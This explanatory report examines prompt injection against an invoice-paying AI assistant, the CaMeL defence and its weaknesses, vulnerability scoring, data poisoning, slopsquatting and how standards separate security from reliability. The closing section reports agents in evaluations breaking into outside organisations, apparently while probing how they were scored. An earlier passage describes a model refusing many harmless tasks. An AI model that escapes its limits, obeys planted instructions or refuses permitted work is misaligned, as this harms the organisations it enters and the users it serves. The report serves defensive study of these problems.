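An engineer first tries to reproduce the attack, since some reported vulnerabilities are not real. *The First CVE Wave* (2026) relays an example from Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl. Anthropic's model Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, but only one was real.

With a learned model, an engineer can also dismiss a real flaw too soon. The assessor's email worked in six of 50 trials. If its true success rate is 12%, an engineer who tries it five times has a 53% chance of never seeing it work. The engineer would need 24 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

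The company then has to decide how urgent the repair is. Security teams commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. The base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with how much harm it does to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Ease of exploitation depends on whether the attacker can work over a network, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do anything.

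The thief works over the internet, needs no privileges and doesn't depend on a clerk's mistake. The harm to integrity is high. If the scorer rates the attack's complexity as low, the CVSS version 3.1 score is 7.5, or high severity. If the scorer rates the complexity as high because the attack fails 88% of the time, the score drops to 5.9, or medium. CVSS has no field for a success rate, so two careful scorers could disagree. The base score is also the same whether the waiting payment is €50 or €500,000, although the company can adjust it for the importance of its own system.

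*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) identifies other gaps. A model that keeps learning may become easier or harder to attack after scoring. An attack may also make a system's decisions worse in ways that the three impact ratings capture poorly. The paper suggests rescoring flaws when a model's behaviour changes, and adding measures such as how susceptible it is to poisoned data. It acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to measure these things consistently across different uses of AI.

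### Why counts of findings mislead

The number of known vulnerabilities is growing much faster than the number that attackers are known to use. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports a forecast of roughly 66,000 CVEs for 2026 and says the volume is running more than 46% above the original forecast. Like Kaspersky, the forecasters point to AI-assisted discovery, but also to changes in reporting.

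*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report for the security company VulnCheck, identified 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with the help of AI, and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. The vulnerabilities were in products such as Microsoft Windows and Linux, and these figures don't measure how often AI products have flaws. The report treats flaws in AI systems separately, and refers to 28 that attackers have exploited.

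The 1.3% is close to the figure for all vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities newly listed as exploited was 1.4% of the number newly published. The number published was 45% higher than in the previous six months, and the number listed as exploited was 10% higher.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing used the company's Claude models to search for flaws, and measures of its results vary widely depending on what people count. Anthropic claimed 23,019 findings. Garrity could trace 126 of them to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one.

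Garrity concludes that people have exaggerated the importance of AI-assisted discovery. The figures support some caution about the 23,019, but finding only one exploited flaw is weak evidence that the others were harmless. Attackers may take months to use a flaw, nobody sees every attack, and a flaw fixed in time is never counted as exploited. The company would learn more by asking whether an outsider can use a particular flaw to move its money.

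### Can anyone remove prompt injection for good?

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He starts with SQL injection, an older attack named after the language used to give commands to databases. An attacker types a command into something like a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the program's command separate from whatever the visitor typed, so the database never treats the typed text as a command.

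A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from everything that came before, whether the company or the thief wrote it. Developers can train a model to favour the company's instructions, but David C says they are then trying to impose a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make.

David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a program with authority that someone without it tricks into acting for them. The thief can't make payments from the company's account, so they trick the assistant into making one. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not have a good use for a language model.

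*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the question as more open. It describes separating instructions from data, "if attainable", as a key research problem, and asks whether anyone could practically build a model that provably keeps them separate.

David C's argument explains why developers have no ready-made fix, but it leaves open whether training could make failures very rare. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, and one of them, GPT-5.5, resisted all 949 attacks without any added defence. The researchers warn that adaptive attacks might still work, and a thief who can send thousands of emails needs only one success. The company therefore has good reason to follow David C's advice and rely mainly on ordinary software to limit what the assistant can do.

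### Mitigations for the invoice assistant

The most direct repair is to **patch the ordinary software** by adding the account checks the assessor recommended. Engineers can test such a check thoroughly because it follows a fixed rule, but they still have to apply the rule everywhere it matters. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a security check that looked for recipients in fields with names like "recipient" and "email", but the email tool it was guarding used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc".

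When the flaw is in a product that many companies use, they need to patch quickly. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 23% of the vulnerabilities on VulnCheck's list by the day of publication. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

The company could **retrain the model** on crafted emails so that it learns to ignore them. Similar emails may then succeed less often, but the Go programs that trained against known attacks still lost to new ones. A company that rents its model may have to wait for the provider to retrain it.

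**Filtering inputs** means removing hostile text before the model reads it. This could stop a careless attacker, but a more careful one can reword the instruction, so David C is wary of filters that look for known phrases.

The company could also **separate trusted instructions from untrusted data** by putting markers around everything a supplier wrote. Markers can make an attack harder, but the model still processes the supplier's text and may follow instructions in it.

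**Cutting permissions** works even when the model is fooled. David C recommends a rule from a conversation between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads something from an outside party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A supplier may ask for payment but not decide where the money goes, so an assistant that has just read a supplier's email should only be able to draft a payment. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar requirement from a verification standard for AI security, that ordinary software and never the model control what an agent may access.

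**Human approval** adds another check, provided the clerk has time to think. If the company handles 50,000 invoices a year and a clerk must approve every payment, the clerk will get about 200 requests each working day and soon start clicking "yes" without reading. If the assistant asks only about new accounts, the clerk might get two requests a day and have time to phone the supplier. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest dividing actions into three tiers on this principle. An agent would need a basic check to read public data, a quick confirmation to make risky changes to the user's own files, and stronger approval to make wire transfers.

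**Monitoring** may let the company catch an attack before it succeeds. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their methods, so failed attempts to use a tool can be an early warning. If the payment software blocks three transfers to unapproved accounts in one morning, someone should look at the emails that led to them.

Finally, the company could **withdraw the feature**. Suppliers send corrections only a few times a year, so a clerk could handle them and the assistant would no longer need to edit payments. Withdrawing the feature would take an afternoon and barely affect honest suppliers. The company should probably do this immediately, then add the account check in case another route exists.

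### How CaMeL limits the harm

CaMeL is a plan-then-execute design that keeps an agent under control even when untrusted text manipulates one of its models. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text.

Suppose a clerk asks a CaMeL version of the assistant to pay invoice 417. The first model, called the privileged model, sees the clerk's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program:

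1. Fetch invoice 417.
2. Ask the second model to find the total and the bank account.
3. Schedule a payment of that total to that account.

The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the invoice but can't use any tools. If the thief's grey line is an instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no step for sending email and the quarantined model can't add one.

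The thief could still get the quarantined model to return his own account number. CaMeL deals with this by running the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from. The account number came from the invoice, so the interpreter labels it as untrusted. Before scheduling the payment, the interpreter applies the company's policy, such as "pay only accounts on the approved list". If the account isn't on the list, the system can refuse or ask a clerk.

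Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. He liked that it relied on established security engineering rather than another model trained to spot attacks. He wrote that such a detector might catch 99% of attacks, but an attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

CaMeL's designers don't claim to have solved prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users may tire of approving exceptions. A supplier can still influence a value that the policy allows, such as the total. If the program pays urgent invoices today and the rest at the end of the month, the supplier can write "urgent" on his invoice. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this "branch steering", because the attacker chooses between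 steps that the plan already contains. They demonstrated it on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The plan included closing cookie notices, so an attacker could disguise a malicious advertisement as one.

The tracking can also have gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes one in CaMeL's interpreter. The interpreter labels a value as secret if a step that depends on a secret changes the value, but not if the secret causes the program to skip that step. The unchanged value can then reveal the secret without carrying the label.

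Splitting the work among several agents can remove the protection entirely. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, hid an instruction in its database, and asked the system to send a coworker a summary of some job applications. The first agent safely passed the database text along as data, but the coordinating agent put that text into a request to the agent that sends messages. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately.

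### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo test suite. Later tests by other researchers found that its security was excellent but often expensive. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a rival design that checks an agent's actions where they reach other systems, includes this comparison on AgentDojo, with CaMeL's policies turned on:

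| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 87.0% |
| Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use for each request | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| Kairos | 1.3% | 84.6% |

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents another rival to CaMeL, reports a similar result. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Both teams had an interest in their own designs doing well, and both had to adapt CaMeL to their setups. But Garby and colleagues also found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

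Much of CaMeL's loss in performance comes from planning without seeing the data. An ordinary agent can open a file, find that the total is on the second page and continue, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write a program that will work on a file it has never seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to give the model full descriptions of what each tool would return before it performed reasonably well.

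Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. On 112 professional tasks, with no policies turned on, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for those two by less than one further point.

Researchers have extended the approach in other directions. Foerster and colleagues' version for agents that use a screen kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. *SPA* (2026) covers agents that store data from one request and use it in another, where a planted instruction could remain in the stored data until a later request. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a small programming language and gave a computer-checked proof of the language's security properties. The agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and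 it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

The invoice company may not need a full CaMeL design. Its assistant does one narrow job, and a single check in the payment software can prevent the most harmful outcome, a payment to the wrong account. CaMeL makes more sense for a general assistant that can read email, share files and spend money, because its owner would have trouble writing a separate check for every harmful combination of actions.

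### False alarms and lost accuracy

Simpler defences can also interfere with legitimate work. In the *AutoDojo* tests (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), two filters reduced the number of harmless tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed text the agent needed. This is a particular risk with invoices, since an honest supplier's request, such as "Please pay €8,100 to the account below", is also an instruction from an outsider.

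Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 50 of the company's 50,000 invoices in a year are crafted, and a filter catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of genuine ones. It will flag 45 crafted invoices and about 500 genuine ones, so one alarm in twelve will be real. Deleting every flagged invoice would leave about 500 genuine ones unpaid, while sending them to a clerk would add two or three checks each working day, which is probably manageable.

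Models without a filter can also be too cautious. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks when Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with no attack present. They suspect the model recognised the setting as a security test, in which case it might refuse less in ordinary use.

Designers may underestimate how much their own defence reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *DRIFT* (2025) presents a defence that checks an agent's actions against a plan and tries to remove hostile text. The paper reports that GPT-4o mini completed as many banking, travel and workplace-chat tasks with the defence as without it. When Ma and colleagues tested DRIFT with the same model on the same three groups of tasks, the defence lowered the completion rate by 18 percentage points.

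The best-known drawback of making image classifiers robust to attack is lower accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues showed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that this loss can be unavoidable. They constructed a task with one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and many weak clues that together are right more than 99% of the time. If an adversary can shift every weak clue slightly, a model that relies on them will be wrong almost every time. To withstand this adversary, a model must ignore the weak clues, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

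That example was constructed, so it doesn't show that real tasks have the same structure. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured several standard image collections and found that pictures of different things differed enough for a classifier to be both accurate and resistant to small changes. They attribute the loss of accuracy seen in practice to the training methods. Whatever the cause, a company that retrains its model to resist attacks should measure the model's reliability again on a fresh sample of ordinary work.

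### Closing the finding

The retest should use adaptive attacks, which needn't take many resources. Ma and colleagues gave a language model six rounds to improve each hostile message, with no feedback except whether it had worked. With GPT-4o mini, this raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from zero to 28%.

The result depended heavily on the user's request. Attacks against PIGuard succeeded 17% of the time when the user specified the whole task and 54% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. The company should therefore retest with the requests its clerks actually make. If they usually tell the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, testing it with a request to pay one named invoice will make it look safer than it is.

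The company also has to decide whom to tell. If it wrote the faulty payment software itself, it may need to inform only the suppliers whose payments were affected. If it bought the software, it needs to tell the seller, since other customers probably have the same flaw. Fazelnia and colleagues recommend recording the affected model and version, the root cause, how an attacker can exploit the flaw and how to mitigate it. Those details would also help an attacker, so the company should use coordinated disclosure.

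Someone at the company then has to accept the residual risk. For ordinary errors, a manager can base this decision on averages. If the assistant still makes 40 errors a year and each costs about €200 to fix, the company can budget €8,000 a year and compare that with what the assistant saves.

The manager can't budget for theft in the same way, because nobody knows how many thieves will try or what methods they will use. A more useful figure is the most the company could lose before somebody notices. If the payment software caps total payments to new accounts at €20,000 a day and a clerk reviews those payments every evening, a thief who finds another way in should get no more than €20,000. The manager can decide whether the company could absorb that loss, and lower the limit if it couldn't.

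## Where do security and reliability overlap, and how do standards divide them?

The manager who accepts the invoice assistant's remaining risk is responsible for both its ordinary mistakes and money lost to thieves. Computer scientists have long disagreed about whether reliability and security belong to one subject or two. Standards bodies disagree too, so a test that counts as evidence of reliability under one standard may count as evidence of security under another.

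### One subject or two?

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues argue in detail for treating security and reliability together. They define **dependability** as the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust, and divide it into availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Security consists of confidentiality plus two of these attributes, integrity and availability. A 1992 version of the scheme made security itself an attribute of dependability.

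In this scheme, accidents and attacks follow the same path. A **fault** causes an **error**, which is a wrong state inside the system, and a **failure** occurs when the system delivers the wrong service. In the supplier's case, the blurred digit in the scan was the fault, the €3,100 in the assistant's records was the error and the underpayment was the failure. In the thief's case, his grey line was the fault, the new account number on the scheduled payment was the error and the theft was the failure. A clerk who checked payments before the money left could have prevented either failure.

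Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault arose during development or in use, and whether somebody meant harm. These allow 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. An attack often depends on an innocent fault as well as a malicious one. For example, a thief can use an AI assistant to steal money if its engineers, meaning no harm, let it pay any account.

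They define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system, whether or not there is an adversary. Poor shielding that lets radiation disturb a computer is therefore comparable to a flaw that lets in a hacker. By this definition, the text reader's trouble with blurred digits is a vulnerability even if nobody can exploit it, but the CVE Program would not give it a number on that basis.

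The opposing view, which Anderson and Needham argued for cryptographic protocols, is that an intelligent opponent makes security a different kind of problem. Someone with this view could accept all the definitions above and still object to how engineers apply them. Avižienis and colleagues list four ways to achieve dependability and security: preventing, removing, tolerating and forecasting faults. Preventing and removing faults work much the same way for both, since a programmer can add a missing check without knowing who would have exploited its absence.

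Tolerating faults is harder. If three different programs read each scan and the assistant takes the majority answer, a smudge that confuses one program will often leave the other two correct. But a thief can keep adjusting an invoice until it fools at least two of them. Forecasting faults is harder still, because attacks have no fixed operational profile (the expected frequency of each kind of input).

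Security and reliability share a vocabulary and many fixes, but Avižienis and colleagues acknowledged that there was no consensus on how to measure them.

### Dividing safety from security by intent

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose a boundary based on intent. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm, and AI security as withstanding deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. They include reliable operation in safety, although a system can have one without the other. For example, a chatbot that often gets film times wrong is unreliable but poses little danger.

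Their main example is sending a message m. To catch accidental damage, the sender adds a checksum, S = CRC(m), a short number that the recipient recalculates on arrival. Random interference will almost always make the two numbers disagree, but an attacker can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To prevent this, the sender can use a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), which depends on a secret key k that the attacker doesn't have.

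The invoice company has the same problem with bank accounts. European account numbers include two check digits, so if the assistant misreads one digit, the number will be invalid and banking software can reject it. But the thief's own account number will pass this check, so the company still needs its list of approved accounts.

Intent therefore helps in choosing a safeguard, but it helps less in sorting flaws, because a flaw exists before anyone decides whether to exploit it. An engineer who finds that the assistant misreads smudged digits can't tell whether the next smudge will be accidental or fraudulent. Lin and colleagues recognise that problems cross the boundary. An attacker who takes over a self-driving car can make it crash, and a predictable bias in a model gives an attacker something to exploit.

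Other people put the boundary elsewhere. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety risk, and that some researchers treat resistance to adversarial inputs as part of safety. If a supplier says its product passed a safety evaluation, the customer still has to ask whether the evaluation included attacks on the product.

### Where standards and laws put robustness

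The differences are clearest in how standards treat robustness, which covers both accidental and deliberate changes. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, discusses robustness under "valid and reliable" but lists adversarial examples and data poisoning under "secure and resilient". The two categories still overlap, because the framework relates resilience to robustness and applies resilience to unexpected as well as adversarial use.

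The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish models of software quality. ISO/IEC 25010 treats reliability and security as separate qualities and puts availability under reliability, so someone who floods the company's mailbox to delay its payments would be attacking a reliability attribute. ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) extends the model to AI and adds robustness, also under reliability. Its description of robustness includes adversarial inputs.

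*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS for assessing AI. It likewise puts adversarial examples under reliability, together with random noise. Falsifying the data that an application needs to operate comes under "safety and security". Leaks of personal data or trade secrets come under "data protection", so assessors may have to consider the same attacker in three parts of the catalogue.

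In this division, reliability mainly concerns the model, while safety and security mainly concern the software around it. This is convenient because the people who train an image classifier can use similar tools to test it on noisy and adversarial pictures.

The catalogue's placement of adversarial examples under reliability also affects whether assessors must consider them. Assessors first rate how much damage a problem in each area could do. They can skip an area with the lowest rating, but reliability can never get that rating. Poretschkin and colleagues reason that if errors did no harm, the owner could replace the application with one that gave random answers. An assessor could therefore skip safety and security for a minor application but would still have to consider adversarial examples.

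Article 15 of the EU AI Act separates reliability from security by cause. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies in a system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The threats the article names include data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

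European standards bodies have divided their work along the same lines, with one planned standard on accuracy and robustness and another on cybersecurity. That work fell behind schedule, which was one reason the EU postponed the requirements. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved their start to December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An assistant that only pays invoices probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but its owner could still use the standards.

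EN 304 223, the baseline requirements for AI from ETSI, another European standards body, covers only security. Its 13 principles span a system's life from design to disposal and address threats such as poisoning and indirect prompt injection. A system could meet them all and still be unreliable, for example by misreading one invoice in ten.

| Document | Where it puts accidental changes | Where it puts attacks on the model |
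|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | Valid and reliable | Secure and resilient |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Reliability | Reliability for adversarial inputs, security for unauthorised access |
| Poretschkin and colleagues | Reliability | Reliability for adversarial examples, with falsified data and leaks elsewhere |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Robustness | Cybersecurity |
| ETSI's baseline requirements | Outside the main subject | Throughout |

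Suppose a company tests its text reader on scans that someone has altered to turn a 3 into an 8. It could legitimately present the result as evidence of both reliability under the Fraunhofer catalogue and cybersecurity under the AI Act, provided the test was a serious attempt to fool the text reader. The company could get into trouble if its reliability and security teams each assumed the other had run the test.

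Organisations can also mistake general guidance on AI for a security standard. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reviewed NIST's framework, a British data protection toolkit and the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI line by line. It recorded 136 concerns about recommendations that could weaken security if followed as written. By the paper's own measure, the NIST framework left 69% of the risks identified in it unaddressed.

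The researchers agreed closely on what to flag, but this doesn't show that the flagged passages would lead to break-ins. They also acknowledge that the British and European documents were meant to protect people's rights or promote trustworthy AI. Their evidence is a reason not to rely on such documents for security, but it doesn't prove that the documents fail at their own purpose.

### How the US military divides its tests

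The Department of Defense's manual 5000.101 divides the work by type of test. Operational testing evaluates whether a system is effective in its mission and suitable for the people who will use and maintain it. Live-fire testing, which traditionally involves firing real weapons at equipment, evaluates whether the system can survive an attack and, for a weapon, how lethal it is.

For operational testing, the manual calls for test data that the developers never see. The data must represent real operations and allow for erroneous inputs. Live-fire testing must include poisoning, evasion, extraction and "interrogation", which means querying a system to obtain information. Testers would therefore try a targeting aid on ordinary battlefield pictures in operational testing and deliberately try to deceive it in live-fire testing.

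The division has exceptions. Evaluations of effectiveness and suitability must also take security into account, and the plans for both kinds of testing must allow for "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning". The word "inadvertent" conflicts with the manual's glossary, which defines data poisoning as a type of attack. The intent is presumably for testers to consider corrupted data whatever its cause.

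The manual leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It therefore wouldn't cover a program like KataGo, which learned by playing against itself.

A newer manual, 5000.103, covers cybersecurity tests during development. It took effect on 25 February 2026 and applies to all the department's systems, according to *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026). (The government now calls the department the Department of War.) Testers must find out how well a system can prevent, detect, analyse and recover from cyber events, and officials use the results when deciding whether to authorise the system.

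This should subject generative systems to some security testing, since they also belong to the department. But Jamison mentions no tests specific to learned models. A team could thoroughly examine the network and servers around a chatbot without testing the chatbot itself with deceptive inputs.

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), a group that includes staff of the department's AI office, warn about gaps like this in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They describe a hypothetical robot that goes through two reviews. Penetration testers look for familiar software flaws, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Nobody checks whether a printed pattern in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously, so it passes both reviews with the problem still there.

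Their remedy is to require a single argument, backed by evidence, that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. This would help with the robot, because someone would have to explain what evidence covers a deceived camera. But Kapusta and colleagues define risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability. Putting all the evidence in one argument doesn't establish how probable an attack is, so the team would still need to assess attacks separately.

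### When corrupted data may be accidental or planted

Suppose the company trains a model on 100,000 old invoices, 100 from each of 1,000 suppliers, to learn which bank account belongs to each supplier. A faulty import changes the account number on 1,000 invoices at random. Each supplier has about one wrong invoice in 100, so the model will probably still learn the right accounts.

A thief who can alter the same records might instead put his own account number on 60 of the 100 invoices from one large supplier. Only 0.06% of the data would be wrong, compared with 1% after the faulty import, but most of that supplier's invoices would have his account number. If the company accepts any dataset with fewer than 0.1% errors, it will accept the thief's changes even though it would reject the faulty import.

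The pattern alone doesn't prove intent, because a clerk who copied one wrong number into a supplier's file could produce a similar one. Avižienis and colleagues define integrity as the absence of improper changes to a system, and for security, "improper" means unauthorized. The company can apply this definition by checking its logs to see who made the changes and whether that person was allowed to. This is easier than establishing a motive, but it won't catch a clerk who is allowed to edit the records and has taken a bribe.

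Either way, the company has to restore clean data and retrain the model. If someone planted the errors, it also has to find out how they got in and what else they changed. Until the company knows the cause, assuming an attack is safer, because an unnecessary search through the logs does much less harm than leaving an attacker with access.

The military manual's phrase "inadvertent or malicious" is therefore reasonable as an instruction to testers. They can test for both in one exercise by adding bad records and seeing whether anyone notices. But they need to include concentrated errors as well as random ones, because random errors alone cover only the inadvertent case.

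### Invented package names

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are ready-made code that they download from public registries. Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If a programmer tries to install one, the installation fails and they lose a few minutes, which looks like an ordinary reliability fault.

Anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI and npm, the main registries for the programming languages Python and JavaScript, so an attacker can ask a model for code, note any package names it invents and publish malicious packages under those names. Security researchers call this **slopsquatting**.

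In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models produce 576,000 code samples. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended and 21.7% of those that open-source models recommended didn't exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages each model mentioned didn't exist. The one model with open weights, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer much worse than the others. But small models may still do badly. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a model with about 1.5 billion parameters invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it recommended.

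The ranking can depend on what the researcher counts. Of the package names GPT-5.4-mini mentioned, 5.0% were invented, the highest share of any model tested. But it also had the lowest share of answers containing an invented name, at 2.2%, largely because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the requests. Those failures would matter to a programmer who wants help, but an attacker could not exploit them.

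An attacker cares most about whether a model repeats an invented name. In a later article, *Package Hallucinations* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues report that about 45% of invented names reappeared every time they repeated the request. This consistency helps the attacker, who can register a name and expect the model to keep recommending it, even though consistent errors are usually easier for a system's owner to work around. Churilov also found 104 names that all five models invented, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models.

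Checking that a package exists before recommending it prevents failed installations, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has already registered the name, because the attacker's package passes the check. Spracklen and colleagues point out that the attacker can also write convincing documentation for it. The company needs to establish that a package is trustworthy, for example by having someone review it before programmers can install it.

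An attack can even make a model score better on reliability. If researchers count an invented package name as an error only while no package has that name, every malicious registration of such a name lowers the measured error rate. Churilov avoids this by checking whether each package existed when the model recommended it, so a name registered later still counts as invented.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an adversary could use, so a model's mistake of inventing a name is a vulnerability as soon as the name is available to register, even if no one has registered it yet. Registering the name is a step in the attack, and it makes the danger immediate. If the registry's rules prevent anyone from taking the name, the mistake remains only a reliability fault.

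So far, people seem to have registered few invented names. Churilov accidentally left a list of them public for six months, then checked whether this had affected registrations. People had registered about 1% of the names, at much the same rate whether the names were public or private. This suggests that publishing lists adds little risk, at least from the attackers active during those months.

The 1% doesn't measure the danger, because some registrations may be innocent and an attacker needs only a few names that models recommend often. At least 23 of the package names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but Churilov ran two separate checks of each name against the live registries.

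### Agents that enter other organisations' systems

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. No outside attacker was directing the agents, so it is hard to say whether these were reliability or security failures.

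These incidents were certainly security failures for the organisations that the agents entered. Someone or something had got in without permission, and the defenders had to stop it whatever its purpose. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI determined that its own agents were probably responsible.

The companies running the tests could reasonably call some of this unreliability. If a setup mistake puts a real server where a practice target should be, an agent that attacks it may be doing what its testers asked. Avižienis and colleagues would class the mistake as a non-malicious configuration fault. The fix is to correct the setup and have a second person check it next time.

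An agent that goes beyond its task is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues class misaligned objectives (goals that differ from what people intended) as a safety problem because no human attacker is involved. The cybersecurity part of Article 15 is similarly limited to unauthorised third parties, and a company's own agent isn't obviously one. Under either approach, a company might leave the problem to the people who measure how well agents follow instructions.

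Measuring how often agents overstep is useful but incomplete. Suppose a test network has 100 possible ways out and the company running it has closed 99. An agent that strays once at random has a 1% chance of finding the open one. An agent that keeps trying a different way each time will find it within 100 attempts, or about 50 on average. The company can't treat the second agent's behaviour as random error, because each failure leaves fewer routes to try.

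The agent behaves like an adversary, but that may not make it one, since an adversary also has its own goals. Avižienis and colleagues allow intruders to be "other systems", but describe intruders as malicious. METR, a research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, thought the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. That suggests no ill will towards Hugging Face, but breaking in still served a goal that the company hadn't intended.

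To design a defence, engineers can ask whether a program might look for another route when the first is blocked, without settling whether it can have goals of its own. If it might, they should include it in the threat model as an insider with whatever access and tools it has, and have testers try to escape from the same position. In the Replit case, by contrast, nothing in the account shows the agent searching for a way around a barrier.

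Weak containment is also an ordinary vulnerability. An outsider who planted an instruction where the agent would read it could use the same open route, so the company has to close that route even if it concludes that its agent got out by mistake.
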